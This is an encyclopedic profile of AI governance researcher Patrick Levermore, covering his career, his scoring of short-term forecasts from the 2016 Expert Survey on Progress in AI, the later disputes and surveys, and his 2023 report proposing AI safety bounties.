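# Patrick Levermore: career and work on AI forecasts and AI safety bounties

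## Career and published work

Patrick Levermore researches AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage the development and use of artificial intelligence. Levermore worked at Rethink Priorities (RP), a think tank, and has since listed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that RP launched, as an affiliation. Nearly all of Levermore's published work consists of two pieces from 2023. One is an analysis that scores short-term predictions from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The other is a report on "AI safety bounties", which are rewards for outsiders who show harmful or dangerous behaviour in an AI model.

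Both pieces deal with practical problems. People drafting AI rules need to estimate when particular abilities will arrive. Surveys of researchers are one source of dates, but they are worth consulting only if earlier answers proved reasonably accurate. Developers and regulators also need to know what a finished model can be made to do, and the people who built it won't find every fault. Software companies have the same problem with security flaws, and many pay outsiders to report them through programmes called bug bounties. In his report, Levermore asks whether that practice would work for AI models.

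The public record does not include Levermore's education, earlier jobs, job titles, dates of employment or current post. The few hints about how Levermore came to work on AI are in comments posted as PatrickL on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Some of the older comments are unrelated to AI. In one exchange, Levermore points a newcomer with policy ideas to posts on US policy careers and on long-term growth in developing countries, and suggests adding animal welfare to the newcomer's list of causes. The comments on AI forecasts came later, so Levermore may have started with a general interest in policy, but a handful of forum comments is weak evidence for this.

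### At Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities (RP) was founded in 2018 and, according to its *About Us* page, works on animal welfare, global health and development, global catastrophic risks and AI, among other causes. Its researchers write largely for organisations and funders deciding where to put money and staff. That probably explains why the bounty report ranks possible programmes and estimates what a trial of one would cost.

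In the survey analysis, which came first, Levermore judged whether AI systems had, by February 2023, reached each of the abilities in the 2016 survey, then compared these verdicts with the probabilities the researchers had given. Two RP colleagues, Michael Aird and Oliver Guest, commented on the work. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a project that publishes expert surveys of this kind, disagreed with some of the verdicts, as did readers on the EA Forum. Levermore answered one reader ability by ability, reversed two verdicts and recalculated the scores. Levermore also kept a tracker of the abilities and invited readers to ask for edit access.

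The bounty project ran from January to June 2023. Early that year, Matthew Gray, an independent writer who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vaniver, had recommended bug bounties for advanced machine learning systems. Levermore replied on LessWrong that the recommendation was probably right, but wanted better answers to several questions before advocating bounties or helping to set them up. Levermore asked how subjective the prize criteria could be before good hunters lost interest, and whether, if the criteria had to be precise, anyone could specify unsafe behaviour that mattered for long-term safety and that existing models did not all show already. Levermore also asked how much the public would find that a company's internal testers would not, whether hunters might produce something actually harmful, and what usually happened to people who won bug bounties.

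Gray was later one of the eleven people whom Levermore interviewed. Rethink Priorities lists them all in the full report, with their posts at the time:

| Interviewee | Post in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Lama Ahmad | Policy researcher, OpenAI |
| Miles Brundage | Head of policy research, OpenAI |
| Ben Bucknall | Winter fellow, Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR AI |
| Matthew Gray | Independent |
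| JJ Hepburn | Chief executive, AI Safety Support |
| Saffron Huang | Co-director, Collective Intelligence Project |
| Brayden McLean | Technical product manager, Anthropic |
| Alex Rice | Chief technology officer, HackerOne |
| Hjalmar Wijk | Machine learning researcher, ARC Evals |
| Thomas Woodside | Advisor, Centre for AI Safety |

Several of the interviewees had direct experience of the subject. Ahmad had organised OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which the report treats as the closest thing to a safety bounty yet run. Brundage was the lead author of a 2020 report that argued for "bias and safety bounties". Rice's company, HackerOne, is a platform on which firms run bug bounties, so Rice had both experience with bounties and a commercial interest in them. Gleave told Levermore that one of the largest benefits of bounties was avoiding the bad incentives of other kinds of testing,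 such as when salaried staff test their own employer's product. Wijk hoped that open testing would reveal new talent for evaluating models. The interviewees do not necessarily endorse the report's contents.

Others at RP helped with the project. *AI Safety Bounties* (2023), the EA Forum summary, names Levermore as sole author and thanks Ashwin Acharya and Amanda El-Dakhakhni for guidance. Ten people gave feedback: Aird, Guest, Onni Aarne, Marie Buhl, Shaun Ee, Erich Grunewald, Joe O'Brien, Max Räuker, Emma Williamson and Linchuan Zhang. Adam Papineau copyedited the summary.

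Levermore finished writing the report in June 2023 and published it later that year. The full text appeared on RP's website, with the summary on the EA Forum and a linked version on LessWrong that credits Gray's earlier recommendation. Levermore also prepared a workbook for people who wanted to set up a bounty, and offered them contacts and advice. *AI Safety Bounties* is the only entry under Levermore's name on RP's list of publications, which does not include the survey analysis.

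### The move to IAPS

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of Rethink Priorities (RP) and remains legally attached to it. RP's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the launch and gave IAPS's mission as reducing risks from the development and deployment of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. The announcement is undated, but IAPS's own launch post mentions work planned for 2024, which suggests that the launch was in late 2023.

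RP is the institute's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that houses and takes responsibility for a project without its own charitable status. According to IAPS, RP's operations department handles the institute's administration and RP's board of directors has final oversight. IAPS raises its own money from philanthropic organisations and individual donors, and refuses funding from for-profit organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* (2024) records a grant of $828,049 in April 2024 for salaries and other running costs, following earlier support in January.

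The institute launched with three teams. The first worked on AI regulation, mainly American standards and legislation, and drew lessons from how other industries are regulated. The second, on compute governance, studied controls on the specialised chips that AI needs, starting with US export restrictions. The third covered international agreements and China. IAPS had staff in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford, and later added a fellowship programme to train people for policy work.

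Many of the people involved in Levermore's report also moved to the institute. El-Dakhakhni has a personal page on its website, as do six of the ten colleagues who gave feedback: Aarne, Aird, Ee, Grunewald, Guest and O'Brien. An April 2024 copy of Rethink Priorities' *Our Team* page has no AI governance section and no entry for Levermore. The whole research group seems to have moved to the new institute together, rather than its members changing jobs separately.

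The direct evidence that Levermore also moved comes from two surviving versions of Levermore's EA Forum profile. The earlier version has 27 comments and gives the affiliation as RP, while the later one has 30 and gives it as IAPS. One of the three added comments helps date the versions. A reader had pointed out that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 might require the Pentagon to set up a bug bounty for AI models. Levermore replied without much enthusiasm, partly because the scheme seemed to be about hacking military systems rather than faults in the models themselves. Congress was still considering the bill, so the reply dates from 2023 and the RP version is older than that. The IAPS version could be from any time after the reply. It shows that Levermore was at least affiliated with the institute, but not when, in what role, or for how long.

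Levermore has no known publications with IAPS. In April 2026 the research section of the IAPS website had author tags for Aarne, Ee, Grunewald, Guest and O'Brien but none for Levermore, although it included pieces on subjects close to the bounty report, such as coordinated disclosure and who should develop AI evaluations. The missing tag is weak evidence about Levermore's work there, because IAPS has said since its launch that it also does nonpublic work, including briefings for decision-makers. A researcher there could be busy for years without a public byline.

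## Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

The best-known forecasts from the 2016 survey are about when AI will be able to do everything human workers do, and in 2023 most of the predicted dates were still decades away. The survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry and winning at the video game StarCraft, and respondents expected AI to achieve some of them within a few years. On 1 March 2023, Levermore concluded in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* that the experts had done "a fairly good job" on these shorter-term forecasts.

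### The survey and its questions

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but they considered these differences small. Most respondents worked in academia.

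The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Other respondents were asked when every occupation would be automated, and their combined forecast was 122 years. These answers are inconsistent, since machines that could do every task could also do every job. It would therefore be useful to know how accurate the same researchers were on questions that could be checked sooner. Grace and colleagues pointed out that many of the milestones were forecast to happen within ten years, and that the results would be evidence of how reliable the experts were.

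Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random, and estimated either how likely each was within 10, 20 and 50 years or how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. AI Impacts defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee, the median estimates for those three probabilities were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. For matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, they were 15, 35 and 55 years.

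Levermore scored only the fixed-probability answers, because the earliest date in the other question, 2026, was still three years away. Between 24 and 52 respondents considered each milestone across the two questions, so if they were split about evenly, each median Levermore used came from only 12 to 26 people.

The framing of the question also affects the forecasts. Respondents gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would be until AI had a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song, but gave a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within ten years. AI Impacts reported that people consistently predicted later arrival when they were given dates and asked for probabilities. Levermore disputed the word "consistently" because, in a sample of ten milestones, he found that this framing produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. He counted speech transcription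 among the five, but it belongs with the earlier forecasts, since respondents gave it a 65% chance within ten years when given dates and 50% when given probabilities.

The full tables support AI Impacts more than Levermore's sample does. Of the 24 milestones that can be compared directly at ten years, the fixed-date forecasts were later for 15, the same for five and earlier for four, by this reference's count. Levermore therefore scored the more optimistic set of answers. The published paper combines the two sets, which sometimes makes a large difference. For example, Levermore's table gives AI an even chance of beating the best Go players, with no more practice games than a human, within 8.5 years, while the paper gives 17.6 years.

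### From forecasts to a score

Levermore asked whether any AI system had publicly passed each milestone, because outsiders can't see what a lab could do if it tried. He allowed a year for the work, since a lab that started on a task once it was feasible should have had a result within that time. He therefore used achievements public by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, to estimate what had been feasible after 5.5 years. For each milestone, he used the probability that the experts had given at 5.5 years.

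Levermore judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine, by looking at each milestone's dates, judging by eye the probability they implied at 5.5 years, and adding up the probabilities. Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead gives 9.2 by this reference's calculation, which supports his estimate.

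For the score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last stated probability whose date had passed. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so at 5.5 years the forecast counted as 10%. He also counted four milestones as 10% although their 10% dates had not yet arrived: deciphering a newly discovered language, proving publishable theorems, matching the best Putnam entrants and writing a bestseller.

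Levermore then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. A 10% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the milestone doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way.

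Applying the formula to Levermore's table of dates and verdicts reproduces the published result. The six milestones that arrived despite a 10% forecast account for most of the total, 4.86 out of 6.80. The seven forecast at 50% add 1.75, and the other 19 add 0.19. Dividing the total by the 32 milestones gives 0.21.

| Probability scored | Milestones | Met | Names of those met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) | Transcribing speech; writing simple Python code; making video of a scene from a new angle; answering open-ended questions; answering questions with no definite answer; explaining moves in a game |
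| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) | Grouping images of unfamiliar objects; sorting very long lists; answering factual questions |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) | Winning the World Series of Poker |

The table also shows the experts' calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match the share of events that happened. The 50% group was about as well calibrated as one could expect from seven forecasts, and the single forecast at 90% is almost no evidence either way. In the 10% group, six of the 24 milestones happened, more than twice as many as forecast. Part of this gap comes from rounding, because drawing straight lines between the stated points gives an average forecast of about 17% for that group, or about four milestones. The experts were still a little pessimistic, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

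The 0.21 is a corrected figure. Before Levermore reversed two verdicts it was 0.19, which the copy on the AI Impacts blog still has.

### How good is 0.21?

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. No other group had answered the same questions, so Levermore created alternative forecasts. One made every date 1.5 times later than the experts' date, another made every date 1.5 times sooner, and two more did the same with a factor of 1.2. A fifth shuffled the experts' dates at random among the milestones. Levermore also calculated the average score for someone who answered 10%, 50% or 90% at random.

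| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' own | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled among milestones | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.27 (average shuffle) |
| Random choice of 10%, 50% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
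| 31% (10 in 32) for everything | not given | 0.21 |

The recalculated scores are original to this report and come from multiplying or dividing the published dates and reapplying Levermore's rounding rule. The spreadsheet with Levermore's working was not available, so it isn't clear why some of the numbers differ.

The experts' forecasts still score better than every shifted version, but by less. Moving the dates by a factor of 1.5 worsens the score by 0.03 or 0.04, compared with 0.05 and 0.08 in Levermore's scoring. These are small margins for 32 forecasts. Changing the verdict on a single milestone from unmet to met, where the forecast was 10%, worsens the average score by 0.025 (though the shifted versions would usually get worse as well). Levermore took the comparison as slight evidence for the experts' dates and against estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away, which is about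 as much as these margins support.

Levermore took the shuffled result as a sign that the experts knew which areas of AI would move fastest. But the 0.31 came from a single random shuffle, which did worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did, so the experts probably had some idea of the order, but the result could be luck. Levermore interpreted the errors as showing that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

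The last row of the table counts most against the claim that the experts did well. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would have matched their score, without any view on whether poker was easier than the Putnam competition. The comparison isn't fair, because nobody in 2016 knew that 10 of the 32 milestones would be met. But the guess didn't need to be exact, since any single probability between 20% and 40% would have scored 0.23 or better.

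Compared with the 31% forecaster, the experts gained 0.021 by giving higher probabilities to milestones that were more likely to arrive. Poker alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of that gain. The experts lost 0.018 because the scored probabilities were inaccurate, mostly in the 10% group.

Dropping Levermore's one-year allowance, and so reading the forecasts at 6.5 years, has less effect than it might seem to, giving a score of 0.23. The choice between the two survey questions could matter more. The paper's full list of milestones has only the 50% dates from the combined answers, and only two of those dates, for Angry Birds and poker, fall within 5.5 years. Levermore's rule would then give the experts a score between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on the missing 90% dates, which is roughly what someone would score by putting 50% on everything.

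### Levermore's caveats and conclusion

Levermore described the piece as a blog post, written quickly and without the checking that Rethink Priorities gives its research reports. Its caveats include partly subjective verdicts and a small sample. Levermore also checked only whether milestones had arrived by February 2023, not whether they had arrived by the dates the experts named.

Rounding down did not hurt the experts' score on these data, although Levermore thought it "unfairly penalises" them because a forecast that had climbed most of the way from 10% to 50% still counted as 10%. Using straight lines between the stated points gives a score of 0.22, very slightly worse than the rounded version. This improves the scores a little for milestones that AI had reached, but it also raises the forecasts for some that it hadn't. For example, the forecast for Angry Birds, a game in which players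 knock down towers with a catapult, rises from 50% to 80%, but no AI had beaten the best human players at it.

Public achievements can understate what was feasible. Levermore suspected that no lab had seriously tried Angry Birds, and labs may have passed other milestones in private, so the count of ten is probably too low. When a reader asked how much difference this made, Levermore roughly guessed that if top labs had attempted four of the milestones a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two. The four were Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, and Go with limited practice.

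That would change the count but barely affect the Brier score, because all of those candidates except Go were scored at 50%, where a milestone adds 0.25 whether or not it is reached. Unnoticed successes among the 10% forecasts are the more serious risk, since each would worsen the experts' score.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to the long-range forecasts, which are what people mostly use the survey for. Levermore had found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics, but that doesn't show that it carries over between time spans. The long-range forecasts are also about high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks, while each milestone is one fairly definite task.

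Levermore said the results meant "maybe not a huge amount at this point", but that readers who had been sceptical of the experts' timelines should move slightly towards them. He wanted future surveys to include questions about what AI had done rather than what was feasible. He also wanted several groups, including professional forecasters and political pundits, to forecast the same events, so that the experts could be compared with real forecasters instead of invented ones.

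Levermore also expected the existing survey to become more informative over time, because another five years would roughly double the data and allow a proper test of the 50% forecasts, only seven of which had come due by the cut-off. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median 50% forecast was exactly ten years, or mid-2026.

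## Disputed milestones and the forecasts after ten years

Readers began disputing Levermore's verdicts within days of publication. The longest list of objections came in a comment from Scott Alexander, a blogger who was grading the same 32 milestones for an essay. The comment mentions "a similar project", and Zach Stein-Perlman's reply calls the commenter "Scott". The essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, came out later in 2023. Alexander agreed with Levermore that the 2016 experts seemed well calibrated, but questioned seven of the verdicts, two of them on Stein-Perlman's behalf.

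### The seven verdicts

Levermore had first counted the StarCraft milestone as met. It required an AI to beat the best human players of StarCraft II at least half the time, given a video of the screen. Alexander pointed out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, could beat 99.8% of players in 2019 but not the champions, and knew of no progress since. Levermore thought "the best human players" might mean professionals in general, whom AlphaStar usually beat, but decided it should mean the very best and changed the verdict to unmet. Another reader thought either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar didn't work from screen pixels, but DeepMind had also limited how many actions it could take per minute, and without that limit AlphaStar might have beaten anyone.

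Levermore changed the verdict on explaining game play from unmet to met. The milestone requires an AI to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that a machine can play well, in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman. Alexander cited Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI and a game of chess in which ChatGPT explained its moves until it started making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well, and asked it to imagine watching an Atari-playing system and describe what was going on. These tests left Levermore "just about convinced". The Atari test is weak evidence, because describing an imagined game doesn't show that ChatGPT could explain the real choices of a strong game-playing program.

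Only the second change affected the experts' score. StarCraft had a forecast of 50%, which scores the same either way. Explaining game play had a forecast of 10%, so counting it as met raised the average from 0.19 to 0.21. Levermore originally scored the invented comparison group with dates 1.5 times later at 0.26 and the one with dates 1.5 times sooner at 0.27. The score for the later dates didn't change, because those dates also give StarCraft a 10% forecast and the two reversals cancel out. The score for the sooner dates rose to 0.29. The experts' lead over the later dates therefore fell from 0.07 to 0.05, while their lead over the sooner dates stayed at 0.08.

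The school essay had to be good enough for high grades in a high school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander was surprised that Levermore had marked this as unmet, since essays seemed a central use of ChatGPT. Levermore had looked for an essay written entirely by AI that had earned a high mark, but found only a university social policy essay that passed with 53 and two history essays that a teacher graded 9 out of 20 or lower. In a separate thread under Levermore's post on LessWrong, a reader gave ChatGPT the survey's own sample question, about whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16 but not a high mark.

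A later comment pointed to better essays from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Levermore agreed that they were good enough but did not change the verdict, because Bing's AI had missed the February 2023 cut-off. Levermore also thought that GPT-4 met the milestone and that OpenAI had probably finished developing it by the cut-off. That should count under the survey's definition, since a leading lab could evidently do the task, but Levermore was scoring only public achievements. Accepting the essay would have given 11 milestones met and a score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

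Alexander had remembered the transcription milestone as matching the best human transcribers, but AI Impacts had asked about a typical person listening to varied accents in a noisy place, so Alexander dropped the objection. Levermore relied on Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI described as very close to human accuracy in English. One reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording with accents and thought it did worse than a typical person would, but Levermore still counted the milestone as met.

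After a few quick tests of ChatGPT, Alexander judged the translation milestone more generously than Levermore did. To meet it, AI must translate as well as a bilingual person with no translation skill, but for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI at translating web pages, and knew of an organisation that still paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. Levermore called this "questionable anecdata" but still counted the milestone as unmet. Alexander eventually accepted the verdict, though with more doubt than about any of the others.

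Stein-Perlman objected that AI had not sorted lists or written Python code in the way the survey specified. For sorting, the system had to learn to handle lists much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore cited a machine-learning-based sorting algorithm that ran 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ routine on up to a billion numbers. The speed test doesn't show whether the system learned in the way the survey required, but Stein-Perlman deferred to Levermore after reading a draft.

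The survey's Python question described a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex, OpenAI's coding model, had trained on public code that included the algorithm in question. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives after training. He drew an analogy with StarCraft, where he thought an AI could surely train on more than a video of the screen. He and Alexander had not settled this point when Levermore replied.

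| Milestone | Levermore's final verdict | Forecast scored | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | Unmet | 50% | 0.21 |
| Sorting very long lists | Met | 50% | 0.21 |
| Explaining game play | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| Transcription | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| Simple Python code | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| School essay | Unmet | 10% | 0.24 |
| Translation | Unmet | 10% | 0.24 |

The experts' score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.26, depending on how the five disputed milestones with 10% forecasts are judged. A score of 0.14 would be good, while 0.26 would be slightly worse than answering 50% for every milestone.

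### Tasks that no lab attempts

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to attempt a task, so some disagreements about the verdicts would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. The clearest case is Angry Birds, where the experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years. One reader thought the game ideal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), since the inputs are simple and each shot's success is easy to judge. Another joked that a researcher at a serious company who solved Angry Birds might be fired for wasting time. If Levermore was right that no lab had seriously tried, the forecast may have been correct even though it was counted against the experts.

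A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers avoided this problem. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", and used fixed dates one, five and ten years away. This is close to what Levermore wanted from future surveys, and the answers are much easier to check. But respondents also have to guess what labs will find worth doing, so someone could be right about Angry Birds just by predicting that nobody would put in the effort.

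### The later surveys

Alexander's most serious criticism was of the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in summer 2022 with the same milestones. Alexander called the new answers "total garbage", because respondents put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT met within months, and at least one that AI had already met. Alexander suspected that the 2016 experts had just been lucky. After a quick look at the data, Levermore agreed that many of the forecasts looked bad but thought some were reasonable, such as the one for a top-forty song, which seemed to have moved from ten years away to about five. Levermore also accepted that, if the verdicts were right, the respondents seemed "pretty poorly clued up on recent developments across the field".

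According to Alexander's essay, a poker program called Pluribus beat a group of players that included a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents' median date for AI being able to win that tournament was 2027. They also gave 2025 for writing simple Python code and for grouping unfamiliar images, both of which Alexander dated to 2021. Respondents may have suspected a trick question or read the wording as strictly as Stein-Perlman did, which could explain these dates but not their forecasts for five milestones that AI had not yet met. They put those four to ten years away, but ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey closed, according to Alexander's judges.

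Alexander suggested that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and choose much the same delay whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the delay had stayed the same. A guess of "about six years" for a medium-hard task happened to work well in 2016 and badly in 2022. If he is right, the 2016 score depended a good deal on when AI Impacts ran the survey.

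The next survey, in October 2023, came almost a year after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers responded. Their dates were earlier than those in the 2022 survey for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, and on average one year earlier. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved much more, from 2060 to 2047. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 forecasts. Fifteen of the dates had moved later and only three earlier, which fits Alexander's explanation better than a steady response to evidence. The survey still included every milestone from 2016, whether or not its authors thought AI had already met it.

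Levermore had wanted to compare AI experts with other forecasters, and later studies partly allow this. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found no overall bias, although forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results that AI reached on four benchmarks, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on these benchmarks, but knowing the field seems to have helped.

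The same tournament has some bearing on Levermore's doubt about whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Selecting the most accurate short-range forecasters therefore wouldn't have favoured any particular view of those risks. The finding doesn't show whose long-range views are right.

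One-year forecasts have done better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who forecast AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth.

### The position in December 2026

Fifteen milestones had a median forecast of exactly ten years, which on a plain reading of the survey put their deadline in mid-2026. Levermore's rule allows labs a year to do the work, which moves the deadline to mid-2027. If the experts' 50% forecasts were well calibrated, seven or eight of the fifteen should be met by then. In February 2023, Levermore counted six as already met, though three of those verdicts (transcription, Python and explaining game play) are disputed. If one or two more are met in time, the experts were about right, and if many more are, they were too cautious.

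The survey's experts gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition within 35 years. This was one of the more distant forecasts, and it now looks far too late. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and its experts 8.6%. The Putnam is a different contest, so the medal doesn't settle whether AI has reached the milestone. But it makes it likely that a leading lab could match the best undergraduates if it tried, which is all the survey's definition requires.

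To meet the milestone for publishable theorems, a system has to prove, "routinely and autonomously", theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and come up with the theorems as well. An Olympiad medal for solving contest problems is therefore little evidence that a system can do this. The 2016 experts gave the milestone a 50% chance of being met within 50 years, while the 2022 respondents' median date was 2037, according to Alexander. Grace and colleagues report 22 years for the 2023 survey, or about 2045, but that figure combines both ways of asking the question, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2022 date.

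The table covers the Putnam competition and six other milestones that Levermore marked as unmet, using the median dates in Alexander's essay.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Probably feasible |
| School essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met on grades in 2023 |
| Translation | 2023 | 2027 | Disputed in 2023; probably feasible now |
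| Top-forty song | 2026 | 2029 | Unmet in 2023; current status unclear |
| Song in a given artist's style | 2026 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023; current status unclear |
| Folding laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023; current status unclear |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | Unmet in 2023; current status unclear |

The last four milestones need specific evidence. A chart hit made entirely by AI would show that the top-forty milestone has been met, but a song can be "good enough" for the chart without reaching it. The artist milestone requires a listening test with experienced listeners. A laundry robot has to match the median clothing store employee on both quality and speed, and a two-legged robot has to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. The 2023 verdicts are too old to settle any of these, so a new overall Brier score would be guesswork.

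The Olympiad result counts against Levermore's advice to put less weight on dates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the experts' dates. Someone following that advice in 2023 would have doubted any date before about 2039 for the Putnam milestone. If a leading lab can already match the best entrants, AI took less than a third of the time in the experts' median forecast. Levermore's test moved all 32 dates by the same factor, so it could check the experts' overall pace but not their date for any single milestone.

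Levermore's remark that games and robotics had moved slower than expected is harder to check. Only one robotics forecast, for folding laundry, was overdue, because the experts had given LEGO assembly and the 5 km race ten years each. There was more evidence for games. The dates for StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes had all passed by the cut-off, and AI had publicly managed none of them. But labs may have lost interest in games. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation for laundry, because a robot that folded clothes at a shop worker's speed would have obvious buyers.

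## The proposal for AI safety bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty first announces which systems people may attack and which methods they may use. A "bounty hunter" who finds a flaw sends in a report on what it is, how serious it is and how to reproduce it. The company pays if its developers can confirm the flaw. Levermore's safety bounties would work in much the same way, but hunters would test how a model behaves instead of looking for ways into the developer's computers.

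*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already asked whether governments or charities might pay for reports of AI flaws when developers would not. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the report led by Brundage, then recommended that developers try bounties. Levermore's report, which Rethink Priorities had published by 24 August 2023, covered the design, costs and risks of such programmes in more detail.

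### What the evidence was

Levermore relied on the interviews, on a 2022 Algorithmic Justice League study of bounties for algorithmic harms, and on the little experience AI companies had. Levermore knew of only two organisations that had run bounties for AI harms: Twitter, which held one on algorithmic bias, and OpenAI, which held the ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022.

OpenAI asked entrants for problematic outputs from ChatGPT. Its judges gave equal weight to whether an entry helped OpenAI understand harms that could arise in ordinary use, whether it was new, and whether it suggested better ways to collect feedback. There were 1,500 entries and 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models. Those prizes add up to $10,000, although *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives the total as $20,000.

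One researcher told Levermore that none of the contest's entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, though some were further examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed the set-up, and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same fault. OpenAI had also put very little time into the contest. Its staff spent about two days on the prize criteria and a few more on judging, roughly 1% to 10% of the time spent on outside testing of GPT-4. With so little effort behind it, the contest is not good evidence for or against safety bounties.

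The case for optimism came mostly from cybersecurity, particularly the claim in the report's summary that bug bounties attract "roughly one participant per $50 of prize money". Levermore calculated this figure by dividing each year's payouts on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, by the number of registered accounts. In 2021 companies paid hunters $57 million and the platform had a million accounts, or $57 per account.

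Dividing one year's payouts by the total number of accounts makes participants look much cheaper than they are, because accounts accumulate from year to year. Dividing by the number of new accounts instead gives about $142 for 2019, $133 for 2020 and $143 for 2021. Most account holders also do very little. According to Levermore's report, less than 1% of HackerOne accounts have ever earned a prize. If that held in 2021, fewer than 10,000 people shared the $57 million, an average of more than $5,700 each.

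It is also unclear whether the prize money is what attracts people, since HackerOne's surveys repeatedly found that its users cared more about learning new skills. Levermore recommended leaderboards, feedback and community events for this reason. He also called the cost comparison only a rough guide.

The better evidence for bug bounties is that companies keep paying them. Payouts on HackerOne rose from $23.5 million in 2018 to $73 million in 2022, and 22 hunters had each earned over $1 million. This suggests that bug bounties are good at finding a small number of very skilled people, which would be useful for AI too, but it doesn't show that participants are cheap.

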